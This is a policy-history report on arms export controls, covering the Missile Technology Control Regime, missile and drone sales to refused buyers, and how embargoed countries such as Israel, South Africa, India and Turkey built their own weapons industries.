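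Iraq's withdrawal alone would probably have halted the work, at least for some years, but Argentina also sent components abroad for destruction, tore down the factory and joined the MTCR. In February 1993 it signed an agreement that let it buy American computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems. *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reports that the defence minister presented the handover of the last "missing" parts and the purchase of sensitive technology as two sides of a deal. The regime's main contribution was to give American officials a standard to cite and other governments a reason to investigate their own companies.

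According to Sidhu, Iraq left the Condor II to pursue an ambitious missile programme of its own, which a war and years of United Nations inspections later dismantled.

### The other programmes that ended

Spector lists eight more diplomatic successes that MTCR standards helped bring about. In most of them, the regime was one of several influences.

| Country | What it gave up | Other influences |
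|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1990 | A satellite launcher with military uses | American pressure, and doubts about the economics |
| Brazil, early 1990s | Two missile programmes, though it kept its satellite launcher | A president who wanted better relations with Washington |
| South Africa, 1993–94 | A ballistic missile and a satellite launcher | The end of its nuclear weapons programme, American sanctions, and poor commercial prospects |
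| Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia, 1990s and early 2000s | Old Soviet missiles | The collapse of the Soviet Union and the wish to join Western institutions |
| South Korea, 2001 | Missiles with a range above 300 kilometres | A bilateral deal with its main ally |
| Libya, 2003 | Its Category I missiles | A wider agreement with the United States and Britain covering nuclear weapons |

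Brazil is the best evidence that the embargo itself had an effect. Bowen reports that it nearly halted work on the country's satellite launcher by cutting off technology, expertise and investment, even though Brazil had obtained some guidance equipment on the black market. Washington also persuaded France not to supply rocket engine technology. After Brazil dropped its military missiles and joined the regime, it could buy parts for the launcher legally.

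Politics and money mattered more in the South African case. The United States imposed two years of sanctions on the state arms company, Armscor, for receiving Israeli rocket technology, but South Africa was also giving up its nuclear weapons, and without them it had much less reason to want a long-range missile. Its government also concluded that building its own satellite launcher would not be the cheapest option. American officials had been making that argument to several countries, using a study that the Pentagon commissioned from the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

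Some of the commitments did not last or left room for other weapons. Taiwan and South Korea later built capable cruise missiles. In 2021 the United States lifted all its limits on South Korean missiles because of the threat from North Korea. Libya finished destroying its missiles only after Muammar Qaddafi's government fell in 2011.

Most of the countries in the table wanted something from the West, such as trade, technology, protection or membership of a Western institution. The regime had much less effect on governments that saw missiles as essential to their survival. Spector names the growth of the Iranian, Israeli, North Korean, Pakistani and Indian arsenals as its worst setbacks. After American threats over its trade, Israel agreed to stop exporting missile technology but kept its own missiles. American pressure led Russia to drop the production technology from a rocket-engine deal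 with India, but India carried on.

Sidhu goes further and argues that the MTCR helped some of these programmes, because officials could point to foreign embargoes when they asked for money to make parts at home. India did officially justify domestic production this way. However, India and Israel had started their rocket programmes long before 1987, so the embargo may have helped supporters in budget debates without being the reason the programmes existed. Bowen believes that India would have got much further by 1997 without the embargo.

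### North Korea's Scuds

North Korea became the main seller to buyers who had been refused elsewhere by copying an imported missile. Egypt probably supplied its first Scud-Bs, Soviet missiles with a range of about 300 kilometres, between 1976 and 1981. According to NTI's *North Korea Missile Overview*, North Korean engineers had produced and tested their own version by 1984. The next year Iran, which was at war with Iraq and struggling to keep its American-made aircraft flying, offered to fund development in return for an option to buy the missiles. North Korea had them in serial production by 1987. When Iran fired them at Iraqi cities, North Korea got performance data that it would otherwise have needed many test flights to collect.

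*Ballistic Trajectory* (Pollack, 2011) uses annual American reports on arms deliveries to estimate that developing countries received about 1,200 ballistic missiles between 1987 and 2009, more than 40 per cent of them from North Korea. The totals are approximate because the reports round most figures to the nearest ten and rely on intelligence of uneven quality. *The Big Three Missile Merchants* (StrategyPage, 2011) gives Russia's share as 33 per cent and China's as 23 per cent.

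Nearly 90% of the missiles arrived by the end of 1993. Deliveries averaged about 150 a year until then and about eight a year afterwards.

Pollack attributes most of this fall to buyers losing interest. Iran and Pakistan learned to make missiles themselves, and Yemen and the UAE already had the small missile forces they wanted. The 1991 Gulf War made ballistic missiles look less useful than Western aircraft, cruise missiles and missile defences, which some Arab states could now buy. American officials also pressed several governments to stop dealing with North Korea.

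Restricted supply may also help explain the collapse in the missile trade. The Soviet Union promised to follow the guidelines in 1990 and China in 1992, just before the trade collapsed, and the two countries account for more than half of the missiles in the count. But North Korea made no such promise, and its deliveries of complete missiles fell at about the same time, which makes Pollack's explanation more convincing for North Korea's sales. For the market as a whole, both causes probably contributed.

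Counts of complete missiles also leave out what replaced them. 38 North's *North Korea's Shrinking Role in the Global Missile Market* (2011) finds that five of the seven known buyers, Iran, Syria, Egypt, Libya and Pakistan, appear to have moved mostly to buying factories and parts. Seizures of North Korean missile parts and materials peaked between 1996 and 2000, when deliveries of complete missiles were at their lowest. MTCR members had agreed not to sell such factories, so a country that wanted one had to buy it from outside the regime.

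The Arms Control Association has pointed out that each supplier joining the MTCR leaves a larger share of the market to those who stay out, which gives them a stronger reason not to join. North Korea, which stayed out, is a good example. It badly needed foreign currency, and it delivered almost two-thirds of the few complete missiles still being delivered after 1993. Sanctions had little effect because it already traded so little with the West.

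Pressure on the buyers worked better in some cases. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scuds to Yemen. The United States allowed the delivery after Yemen promised it would be the last.

Pollack notes that the MTCR and China's promises also lowered the range and sophistication of the missiles on sale. The North Korean family of liquid-fuelled missiles remained widely available. These are harder to maintain and operate than solid-fuelled missiles, but they could still threaten a nearby city.

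### China's sales to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan

Saudi Arabia's purchase of Chinese missiles in the 1980s is the clearest case of supplier substitution in the missile trade. Iran had begun firing missiles at Iraqi cities in 1985, and the Saudi government wanted similar missiles to deter an attack. The United States refused to sell it the short-range Lance missile, so the Saudis went to China. Khaled bin Sultan, the commander of their missile forces, later said China could supply the weapon "at speed and without constraining conditions".

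In March 1988 news broke that Saudi Arabia had Chinese DF-3 missiles with a range of about 2,700 kilometres. They could reach far more countries than the weapon Washington had refused to sell the Saudis, so in this case the refusal left the region with a more dangerous missile. Saudi Arabia bought only a small number, fewer than 100, and did not fire them even when Iraq launched Scuds at it in 1991.

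The dispute over Pakistan was partly about what the rules covered. China advertised its M-11 missile as having a range of 280 kilometres, just short of the regime's 300-kilometre threshold. American officials replied that the M-11 would fly more than 300 kilometres with a smaller warhead that still weighed over 500 kilograms. The United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies, lifted them in 1992 in return for a promise, imposed more, and lifted those in 1994 after China accepted the American way of measuring range.

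In 1996, reports described China supplying blueprints and equipment for an M-11 factory in Pakistan. China made further promises in 1998 and 2000. Spector counts China's 1992 decision not to send M-11 and M-9 missiles to Pakistan as a success for the regime, but Sidhu lists shipments of both in the early 1990s as a failure. Pollack also reports that Pakistan acquired solid-fuelled missiles from China in those years, so the success looks doubtful. American pressure may have stopped only the export of complete missiles. Pollack's data show none from China after 1992, although the American figures could have missed some, and Chinese companies went on selling parts and know-how to Pakistan, Iran and others.

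### How many states have missiles?

How much the regime achieved depends on which missiles one counts. Karp writes in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* that more than two dozen countries were moving into long-range rocketry in the late 1970s. In 2018 Spector found that ten states had both powerful missiles and weapons of mass destruction: the nine nuclear powers and Syria, which had chemical weapons. Iran, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan, Yemen, possibly Ukraine, and a few countries with ageing Scuds had powerful missiles but no weapons of mass destruction. The great majority of countries had neither.

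*The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2017), a research paper from the University of Pennsylvania, used a dataset of every ballistic missile that any country held in May 2017. It concludes that the regime slowed the spread of ballistic missiles and limited newer owners to fairly basic ones. It also warns that importing missiles tends to lead countries to produce their own.

Other counts look worse for the regime. The Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation Youth Group's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025) names ten Middle Eastern states with ballistic missiles, including Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar. That count includes missiles of any range, while Spector considered only those above the regime's threshold.

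In *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, Alberque and Wright (2021) count 23 states and one armed group with cruise missiles, up from three states in 1987. The 1987 figure must leave out anti-ship missiles, since Bowen cites a 1990s estimate that more than 70 countries had them. Even so, cruise missiles spread much faster than long-range ballistic missiles under the same regime.

Spector concludes from the map of missile owners that the regime and the norm it established have suppressed proliferation "to a remarkable degree". Sidhu calls its success against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "minimal at best and dubious at worst". They disagree mainly about how much credit the MTCR deserves for programmes that also had other reasons to end. Spector accepts that outside events helped in almost every case, but argues that diplomats could take advantage of them because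 the regime had already made missiles a recognised problem. Sidhu gives at least as much weight to changes of government and improved regional security.

A report for the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff was as critical as Sidhu, finding that the regime had not achieved its core purpose, according to the Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*. Mistry (2003) takes a middle position in *Beyond the MTCR*, arguing that the regime can weaken a state's determination for a time but cannot prevent it from eventually building missiles. Alberque and Wright reach much the same view.

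Nobody can say how many countries would have missiles today without the MTCR, but the evidence favours a moderate version of Spector's view. Condor II, the Brazilian launcher and the scarcity of good missiles for sale after 1993 all suggest that the regime raised the cost of getting missiles, which matters most to a government already unsure whether it wants them. The regime's ability to deny missile technology to Iran, North Korea and Pakistan shrank each year, and all three now have missiles that can carry a heavy warhead more than 1,000 kilometres.

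### Refused drones

The guidelines treat drones as missiles. That made sense in 1987, when the members had in mind pilotless aircraft that might fly one way with a nuclear or chemical load. It was less suitable once armed forces began using drones that circled for many hours, fired small guided weapons and returned. General Atomics' MQ-9 Reaper exceeds the 500-kilogram threshold, so the United States applied the same presumption of refusal to it as to a ballistic missile.

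American refusals are hard to date because Washington seldom announces them. *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (Dent and Rumley, 2025) describes repeated rejections of Middle Eastern partners and cites an October 2015 Defense News report on a renewed call for drone sales to Jordan. By July 2020, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had both asked for large American drones and failed to get them (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). In September 2025, the UAE and several Eastern European countries were still struggling to buy the best American drones (Al-Monitor, 2025).

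China, Israel and Turkey supplied many of the countries that wanted drones. Janes (2020), a defence publisher, counted at least 14 countries that had ordered or received Chinese armed drones in the previous decade. Chinese models were in service in Algeria, Egypt, Indonesia, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and Jordan also bought some. *MTCR Under Control?* (Robertson, 2020), a trade-press article, cites SIPRI figures suggesting that China may have signed contracts for more than 200 CH-4 and Wing Loong II drones, mostly for the Middle East. Chinese and Saudi companies have set up a joint venture to make drones in Saudi Arabia.

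These sales mostly did not break the MTCR's rules. China, Israel and, to a smaller extent, Turkey offered drones that carry less than 500 kilograms. Such drones fall in Category II, where governments may approve sales case by case. A 2017 RAND study described the CH-4, the Wing Loong and Israel's Hermes 900 as "near Category I". Turkey has been a member since 1997 and could export its smaller armed drones without leaving the regime. Some press and expert reports name China as an exporter of Category I drones, despite its 1992 promise.

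### How good were the substitutes?

Robertson reports that Jordan was getting rid of its Chinese CH-4B drones and that only about 10 per cent of Iraq's were fit to fly, perhaps partly because of how Iraqi crews maintained them. In the formula for effective denial, that rate would cut the quality weight to about a tenth of what it would be for a fully serviceable fleet.

Two troubled fleets are weak evidence about how other countries' Chinese drones have performed. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE also put them into service, and most countries do not publish how many of their aircraft can fly.

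Chinese, Israeli and Turkish drones also cannot connect to Link 16, the secure data network that American forces and many of their allies use. This is a serious gap for a country that expects to fight alongside the United States, because the drones cannot pass targets directly to American aircraft or ships. It matters much less to a government that wants to watch a border or attack insurgents on its own territory. Israel's drones also have the advantage that its own forces have tested them in operations.

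### Was it refusal or price?

American officials and drone makers have blamed the lost sales on Washington's refusal to sell. Robertson questions whether the Chinese drones were competing with American ones, since they appeared to sell on price alone, while General Atomics told the magazine that it "does not compete on price". On this view, some buyers would have chosen the cheaper aircraft even if Washington had offered them a Reaper.

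Price probably explains part of the market, especially among poorer countries that may never have sought an American drone. It explains less about Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which could afford MQ-9 Reapers and had asked for them. In the spring of 2025, after years of using Chinese drones, Saudi Arabia asked the United States for more than 100 MQ-9s, about half as many aircraft as China had reportedly contracted to sell to all its customers by 2020. Saudi Arabia would have had little reason to ask if it had chosen Chinese drones mainly for their price.

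Concerns other than the MTCR also held back American sales. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the United States did not supply large drones to Ukraine because officials feared that rival governments might get hold of the technology. Members of Congress objected to arming Saudi Arabia and the UAE because the two countries' air strikes had killed civilians in Yemen.

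### The American reinterpretations

The United States first tried to change the rule by agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes a white paper that American officials presented to the other members in 2017 and a March 2018 proposal to move slower drones into Category II. American officials revised the proposal several times, but the regime decides by consensus, and the members did not reach one.

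On 24 July 2020 the first Trump administration announced that the United States would unilaterally treat some Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. The change covered the Reaper and the larger Global Hawk but not cruise missiles, which fly faster. The presumption of refusal no longer applied to the selected drones, although officials still had to approve each sale. The Biden administration kept the policy.

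The second change came on 15 September 2025, when the State Department said it would review requests for drones as it does requests for piloted fighter aircraft, case by case and under its general policy on arms sales. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to be the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". American officials left aircraft out of the regime in 1987 because the market was too large and well established to control, and by 2025 they were applying much the same reasoning to drones.

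Dent and Rumley welcomed the 2025 change but said it needed clear standards on which drones to sell and to whom. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center had argued against the 2020 change. She thought it would encourage other states to ignore the guidelines and would not win back markets that China and Israel already dominated, because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones that the restriction had never covered. In 2018, Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, worried that loosening the rule for drones could justify loosening it for conventionally armed missiles later.

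Stohl's forecast about sales held up for at least the first few years. Five years after the first reinterpretation, large American drones had still gone mainly to close allies. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 list of recipients of American Category I drones contained only France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, all members of the regime. It left out Japan and South Korea, which Robertson says had bought Global Hawks, but they are members too.

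Some buyers that the United States had refused later asked again. It approved eight MQ-9Bs for Qatar in March 2025, and the September change cleared the way for the Saudi request. Deliveries may take years, though, and by then the buyers may own more drones from other sellers. Turkey and China had also been selling drones and providing training for years by the time American policy changed.

A third relaxation followed in 2026. *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, by the American law firm Steptoe, describes a Commerce Department rule of 13 August that eased controls on some civilian, dual-use and military drones and parts. One reason was that items the United States had treated as sensitive were available from foreign suppliers.

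### Why the missile control lasted longer

The drone control failed partly because more countries were willing to sell. After 1993 a Middle Eastern country that wanted a complete ballistic missile had, as far as the records show, one supplier. A country that wanted an armed drone in the late 2010s could choose among China, Israel and Turkey, depending on its politics. The Soviet Union had promised to restrict missile sales as its foreign policy changed at the end of the Cold War, and China had made a similar promise partly to get American sanctions lifted. The United States could not easily ask Israel, or Turkey, a NATO ally, to stop exporting a weapon that American forces used every day.

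The 500-kilogram threshold also worked much better for missiles than for drones. A government that wants a nuclear force would give a quality weight of zero to a missile that cannot lift a nuclear warhead. But a drone that carries 200 kilograms can do most of what buyers wanted from a Reaper, including watching a road all day and destroying a vehicle. Drone makers could therefore meet nearly all the demand with a smaller aircraft and stay within the rules.

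Buyers who were refused missiles could often buy other weapons instead. Saudi Arabia and the UAE bought Western aircraft and air-launched missiles for long-range attacks, which made a bigger ballistic missile force less attractive. Nobody offered them a Western alternative to the armed drone on similar terms, and each new war in which drones were used increased demand for them.

Governments were also more willing to treat long-range missiles as a danger in themselves. As early as the 1978–79 talks with the Soviet Union, American officials suggested putting ballistic missiles at the top of a list of "weapons of ill repute", according to CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. The United States used money and diplomatic favours to get Argentina, South Africa and others to give up their missiles. American drone manufacturers, by contrast, lobbied for years to be allowed to sell more, and the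 government eventually agreed.

The spread of cruise missiles suggests that these conditions mattered more than the rule. Cruise missiles were on the MTCR's list from the beginning, with the same weight and range limits and presumption of refusal as ballistic missiles. But many countries already had anti-ship cruise missiles that they could convert to hit targets on land, and the parts were easier to buy than those of a ballistic missile. The number of states with cruise missiles rose from three to 23 while the members were refusing to sell them.

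## How far do refused buyers get in making weapons themselves?

Iran and Pakistan eventually made missiles like the ones that MTCR members refused to sell them. Other refused buyers have tried to make their own fighters, tanks, guns and rocket engines. Most of the well-documented buyers got something into service, a few of them within about five years, but they usually kept importing engines or electronics.

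### Why refusal encourages home production

A buyer under embargo that still imports weapons has to pay middlemen, wait longer or accept something worse. Levine, Mouzakis and Smith (2000), in *Arms export controls and emerging domestic producers*, point out that this gives the buyer more reason to produce at home. Their model of the arms market compares free trade, export rules that each government sets by itself, and a cartel of producers. All three work quite differently once buyers can make their own weapons.

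The strength of the incentive depends largely on development costs. Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues, in *Military Procurement, Industry Structure and Regional Conflict*, split the cost of a weapon into set-up, research (which rises with the quality wanted) and a constant amount for each unit made. They represent an export control as a cap on quality, so that a buyer can import only a fraction γ of the quality that the seller's own forces get. Countries without an arms industry cannot start one in this model, but its parts give a rough test of when starting one would pay:

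c + (F + R) / n < P / γ

Here c is the cost of making each unit, F the set-up cost, R the research cost, n the number of units the buyer needs and P the import price. The ratio P/γ is the cost of enough inferior imports to equal one refused weapon.

Suppose a fighter sells for $50 million, costs $40 million to build, and needs $4 billion of research and set-up. Without an export control, home production breaks even at 400 aircraft. If sellers offer only a version worth 60 per cent as much at the same price, home production breaks even at 93, because matching one refused fighter with imports now costs $83 million. This assumes the home-made fighter is as good as the refused one. If it is only 70 per cent as good, the break-even order rises to 219.

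A refusal is therefore most likely to create a new producer when the buyer needs many units, has the technical ability to make them and cannot buy a close substitute elsewhere. Each seller that joins a supplier regime's refusal also gives the buyer more reason to make its own weapons. *Arms Trade and Arms Races* (Garcia-Alonso and Levine, 2007) concludes that controls on sellers alone will not stop countries from acquiring arms industries, although the controls may leave importing countries better off.

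The buyer also has to guess how long the refusal will last. Levine and Smith (2000), in *Arms Export Controls and Proliferation*, treat an arms industry as an irreversible investment, since a government cannot get its money back if it no longer needs the factory. In the fighter example, a country that needs 150 aircraft gains $2.5 billion by building the factory if the refusal lasts, but loses the same amount if sellers relent just as the factory opens. On cost alone, it should build only if it thinks the refusal is more likely than not to last, and it may do better to wait. A government that expects a war soon may build anyway, as insurance.

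Hall and Wylie (2010), in *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology*, object that these models use research spending as a stand-in for innovation, which hides how hard and uncertain the work is. The example assumes the buyer knows that the work will cost $4 billion and succeed, but real buyers know neither in advance.

### Israel

Israel's main suppliers, France and Britain, stopped supplying it with weapons after its war with its Arab neighbours in June 1967. France also kept $160 million that Israel had paid in advance, according to Jenkins, and Israeli agents responded by taking five gunboats, which Israel had already bought, from the port of Cherbourg.

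At first Israeli factories made spare parts for the French aircraft Israel already had, which kept most of them flying until American Phantom fighters arrived in 1970. By the early 1970s they were also producing the Nesher, a close copy of the Mirage 5 fighter that France had withheld. Replacing the refused aircraft with a near equal took Israel about four years. In *Armaments After Autonomy*, DeVore attributes this speed to Israel's existing ability to build some French-designed weapons and to technology transfers from the United States. The Kfir, a more powerful fighter that followed, had an American engine.

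Israel's government then tried to make the country self-sufficient. DeVore records that the defence industry grew from 14,000 workers to 80,000 between 1967 and 1984, and came to meet 44 per cent of the armed forces' weapons needs. Its most ambitious project was the Lavi, a fighter meant to rival the American F-16. By the early 1980s the Lavi was using 15 per cent of the defence budget and a quarter of the industry's workers, even with $550 million of American aid.

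Israel needed to build hundreds of Lavi fighters to bring the price down, which meant exporting them in competition with the American companies that supplied Israel. Congress and the Pentagon objected, and Israel cancelled the project in 1987. The defence minister, Yitzhak Rabin, argued that Israeli weapons still relied on American and European engines and other critical parts, so they would give the country only a little extra time in an embargo. From the late 1980s Israel imported about 80 per cent of what its forces needed.

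Israeli companies were more successful at improving weapons the country already had. Between 1968 and 1973 they rebuilt more than 700 ageing British Centurion tanks with better guns, engines and aiming equipment. When the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah found ways to penetrate Israeli tank armour in 1996 and 1997, one company designed extra plates for the Merkava tank in under 14 weeks and for the older M60 in 11. DeVore argues that this ability to adapt quickly in wartime is the main military benefit of a home arms industry. A home industry also helps a country cope with small refusals. Britain refused 237 export licences for Israel between 2000 and 2008, and Jenkins notes that Israeli firms could maintain and upgrade foreign weapons during such interruptions.

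### South Africa

South Africa had far more warning than Israel. The United Nations called for a voluntary arms embargo in 1963 over apartheid, the country's system of racial segregation, and made it binding in 1977. In between, South Africa bought licences to make French armoured cars and helicopters and Italian jet trainers. Its arms workforce grew from 1,000 in 1961 to 130,000 in 1989.

The binding embargo also had gaps because each supplying country decided for itself which goods were covered (Berwaldt and da Silva, 2022, *International Embargoes and Defense Industries*). South Africa could keep getting French Mirage F1 fighters and Italian light attack aircraft by arguing that the licences predated the embargo. The UN did not tighten the rules until 1986.

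In the early 1980s South Africa introduced the G5, a long-range towed gun, and later a wheeled version, the G6. DeVore counts them as the country's only wholly indigenous major weapon of these wars. But they owed much to Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery designer who went to prison in the United States for helping to supply South Africa in breach of the embargo. The country's other new weapons relied more openly on foreign parts. Its mine-resistant vehicles used imported truck chassis, and its Ratel fighting vehicle combined a German chassis with a French turret.

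These weapons served South Africa well for years in its wars in Namibia and Angola. Berwaldt and da Silva suggest that the country did not need the latest equipment because it was ahead of its neighbours. That was true only until the Soviet Union sent newer weapons to Angola. By the late 1980s South Africa's rebuilt tanks and Cheetah fighters were increasingly outmatched, and it could neither design replacements nor import them. Its effective denial had grown, even though its factories were producing more, because it now had to match more advanced weapons.

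### India's rocket engine

The Indian case involves a single part, so its delay is easier to date. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which stay liquid only at extremely low temperatures. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical rocket engines, so a rocket with one can carry heavier satellites to the high orbits used for communications.

*Delayed Technology Transfer to Developing Countries in Strategic Sectors*, by Prasad, Jishnu and Kumar, describes India's attempt to buy engine technology abroad. India first considered an American offer but could not afford it. In January 1991 it agreed to pay the Soviet company Glavkosmos 2.35 billion rupees for two engines and the knowledge to make more. The United States objected that the deal broke MTCR rules and threatened both sides with trade penalties. Under a new contract in 1994, India got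 seven finished engines but not the technology to make them.

India's space agency launched rockets with six of those engines between 2001 and 2010, and two of the launches failed. The first flight of an Indian-made engine, in 2010, also failed. The second such flight succeeded in January 2014, about 20 years after India had lost the promised technology.

The Indian engine did the same job as the Russian one on the same family of rockets, so its quality weight for launching satellites should be close to 1. But India's rivals had advanced in the meantime. Prasad and colleagues cite a 2001 assessment that put the Indian space programme one generation of technology behind Japan, China and Europe, and two behind the United States and Russia.

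Blaming part of this delay on the blocked transfer is reasonable, but the embargo cannot account for all 20 years. Indian engineers took a long time to perfect vacuum brazing, a way of joining the metal parts of the engine's thrust chamber, and they would have had to learn it even with a full set of Russian drawings. Having seven finished engines probably also made the work less urgent. But India already had French engine technology, which it had obtained in exchange for labour and hardware for Europe's Ariane rocket and used in an earlier stage of the same Indian rocket.

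### Turkey

The American embargo of 1975 to 1978 led Turkey to start building an arms industry, but for a long time the country achieved little. Özer (2019), in *The Rise of the Turkish Defense Industry*, attributes this to a lack of money and political will. In the 1980s Turkey formed joint ventures with American companies, which brought in skills but did not make the country independent.

The industry grew much faster after 2003. According to the government's own procurement agency, Turkish producers met 25 per cent of the armed forces' needs in 2003 and 60 per cent in 2016, while military spending hardly changed. Özer attributes the growth partly to the wars in Iraq and Syria, disagreements with allies over Kurdish groups, and the popularity of home-made weapons with voters, so the old embargo was only one of several reasons.

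A later interruption had a quicker effect. Turkey had relied on Israeli surveillance technology, and it sped up work on its own drones when relations with Israel broke down around 2010. By the middle of the decade it had an armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, which became a successful export. The TB2 used an engine made in Austria and a Canadian camera. Canada stopped exporting the camera in 2020 because of the drone's use in Azerbaijan's war with Armenia, and the Turkish company Aselsan supplied a replacement.

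Turkey has found engines for larger weapons harder to replace. It designed its Altay tank to use German and Austrian parts in the power unit, and Berwaldt and da Silva note that this dependence also limits whom Turkey can sell the tank to. KAAN, the stealth fighter Turkey is developing, first flew in February 2024 with two American F110 engines, the type used in many F-16s. In September 2025 Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, said that Congress was holding up licences for more of them. Turkey was still developing its own engine for the aircraft.

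### Australia's abandoned project

The United States refused to supply Australia, a close ally, with self-protection equipment for fighter aircraft, which warns pilots of enemy radar and missiles and helps defeat them. Australia spent many years developing its own version, with some success. The United States then gave it access to the American technology, and in 2009 Australia stopped its research on such systems for fast jets.

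Hall and Wylie say it is still debated whether Australia's project led Washington to relent. If Washington relented because Australia was close to having its own system, the project got Australia the item it had been refused, which is more than most successful projects achieve. If Washington would have relented anyway, Australia spent years on something it did not need. They advise governments to be wary of spending heavily on home-made substitutes, but accept that such work may put pressure on a supplier in a way nothing else can.

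### How long it took and what stayed foreign

| Country and refusal | First working substitute | Time taken | Quality | Foreign help or parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: French fighters, 1967 | Nesher, early 1970s | About 4 years | Close to the refused aircraft | French design; American engines in later fighters |
| South Africa: UN embargo, binding from 1977 | G5 gun, early 1980s | About 5 years, after 14 years' warning | Good gun, but tanks and aircraft outmatched by the late 1980s | Bull's designs; truck chassis, turrets and aircraft |
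| India: rocket-engine technology, lost by 1994 | Indian engine, 2014 | About 20 years | Did the same job | Russian engines until 2010 |
| Turkey: American arms, 1975–78 | Few major weapons before the 2000s | Decades | Mixed | Licences, joint ventures and engines |
| Turkey: Israeli surveillance technology, about 2010 | Armed drones, mid-2010s | About 5 years | Good enough to export widely | Austrian engine; at first a Canadian camera |
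| Australia: fighter self-protection, before 2009 | None for fast jets | Many years | Partial success | American equipment in the end |

The times range from about four years to several decades. Most of the buyers with short times already had a design to copy or had spent years making similar products under licence. Turkey's drones were also much simpler than a fighter. India had to master an unfamiliar manufacturing process and took four or five times as long.

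Countries that build their own weapons most often still depend on foreign suppliers for engines. India's Tejas fighter uses an American engine, as do KAAN and the Kfir. The hottest parts of a modern jet engine work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so engine makers depend on casting and cooling methods they have refined over decades. A buyer can take a finished engine apart and measure every piece without learning how to make those parts.

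Countries that are not under embargo also depend on foreign parts. DeVore notes that imports make up more than 40 per cent of the content of British-built weapons. Unlike an embargoed country, Britain has suppliers that are willing to sell to it.

Keeping up also gets more expensive. DeVore cites estimates that the cost of weapons rises by 6 to 10 per cent a year, while a healthy rich economy grows by about 2 per cent. At 8 per cent, costs double every nine years. In the 1970s many governments believed that a country could climb a "ladder of production" from repairs to licensed manufacture to its own designs. Israel and South Africa reached the middle quite quickly but found the top too expensive.

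Most of these buyers also got some supplies from abroad while they were building their own weapons. Israel received Phantoms, India its seven Russian engines, and Australia the American equipment, while Turkey resumed buying American arms after 1978. South Africa, which got the least from abroad, ended the 1980s with the most serious shortage. Foreign supplies reduced the harm done by the refusal, but they also removed much of the reason to finish the home-made version. A refusing government may therefore be able to end a project that its years of refusal encouraged if it offers to sell at the right moment.

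### The attempts that left no record

Successful projects appear in parades and books, while failed ones often end quietly inside a defence ministry. Hall and Wylie note that few cases have enough public information to study. Suppose 20 refused buyers try to build a weapon and five succeed. If researchers write up all five successes but only two of the failures, the success rate among published cases is 71 per cent, while the true rate is 25 per cent.

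Some buyers never start a weapons project. Brauer (2007), in *Arms Industries, Arms Trade, and Developing Countries*, finds that some states leave the arms industry or stay out of it even though they have the capacity to take part. Those that stay out do not appear in a list of projects, but the refusal may have worked on them, at least if they could not buy elsewhere.

Leaving out unfinished projects also makes the average time too short. The average includes the 20 years for India's engine because the engine eventually flew. It would omit Turkey's fighter engine, which has no completion date yet, and Argentina's Condor II missile, which Argentina gave up.

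The best way to measure the effect of a refusal would be to compare embargoed states with similar states that could buy freely. Berwaldt and da Silva compare South Africa, India and Turkey, which all faced embargoes, with Brazil, which did not, using history and policy documents rather than statistics. Embargoes seem to have started or sped up the arms industry's growth in South Africa and Turkey. But Brazil's industry also expanded in the 1970s, and it now exports light attack aircraft and rocket artillery, so a country does not need an embargo to become an arms producer.

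But the choice of countries weakens the comparison. Berwaldt and da Silva picked them from a SIPRI dataset of arms industries, which excludes any embargoed country that failed to build an industry. DeVore likewise considered only countries with a defence industry. Brazil is also an imperfect comparison, because it faced no general arms embargo but was refused rocket technology by the MTCR's members.

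Jenkins compares Israel, which had repeatedly lost suppliers, with South Korea, which relied on the United States for its security. Israel tried to make complete fighters, tanks and warships. South Korea also built an arms industry, which later exported weapons. Jenkins concludes that the strength and steadiness of a country's ties to its main supplier affect what kind of arms industry it builds.

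Governments have other motives for making weapons besides fear of being cut off by suppliers. DeVore describes a widespread belief, strongest in East Asia, that making advanced arms raises a country's standing and trains engineers for civilian industry. Japan, South Korea and Brazil invested heavily in arms production during long periods of peace. Embargoed states would therefore probably have built some of their weapons anyway, though perhaps later and with more foreign help. Attempts at complete self-sufficiency are easier to trace to a supplier's refusal. Israel pursued it after 1967 and gave it up 20 years later, when American supplies were more reliable and the cost had become too high.

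## Did controls keep computers and chips from the Soviet Union and Russia?

Rocket engines change slowly, so India's was still useful when it finally flew, 20 years after the country lost the technology it had been promised. Computers improve so quickly that a machine seven years out of date does only a small part of the work of a new one. This makes it harder for a buyer who has been refused computers to catch up by copying them, and harder for a government to decide which ones are still worth refusing.

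### How CoCom decided what to refuse

CoCom began work in Paris in January 1950 without a treaty, and its members had no legal duty to follow its decisions. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a report to the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (1979), describes three lists that the members kept, covering munitions, nuclear items, and industrial goods with possible military uses. They banned some of the industrial goods outright, limited the quantity of others, and allowed sales of the rest if the seller's government watched how the buyer used them. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 118 by July 1958. In 1958 the members also began to control computers.

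A company that wanted to sell a banned item applied to its own government, which took the request to a weekly meeting where every member had to agree. Members turned down only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. These figures make the embargo look looser than it was, because companies had little reason to apply for sales they expected Washington to block. Computers made up more than half the value of the approved exceptions in every year from 1974 to 1977.

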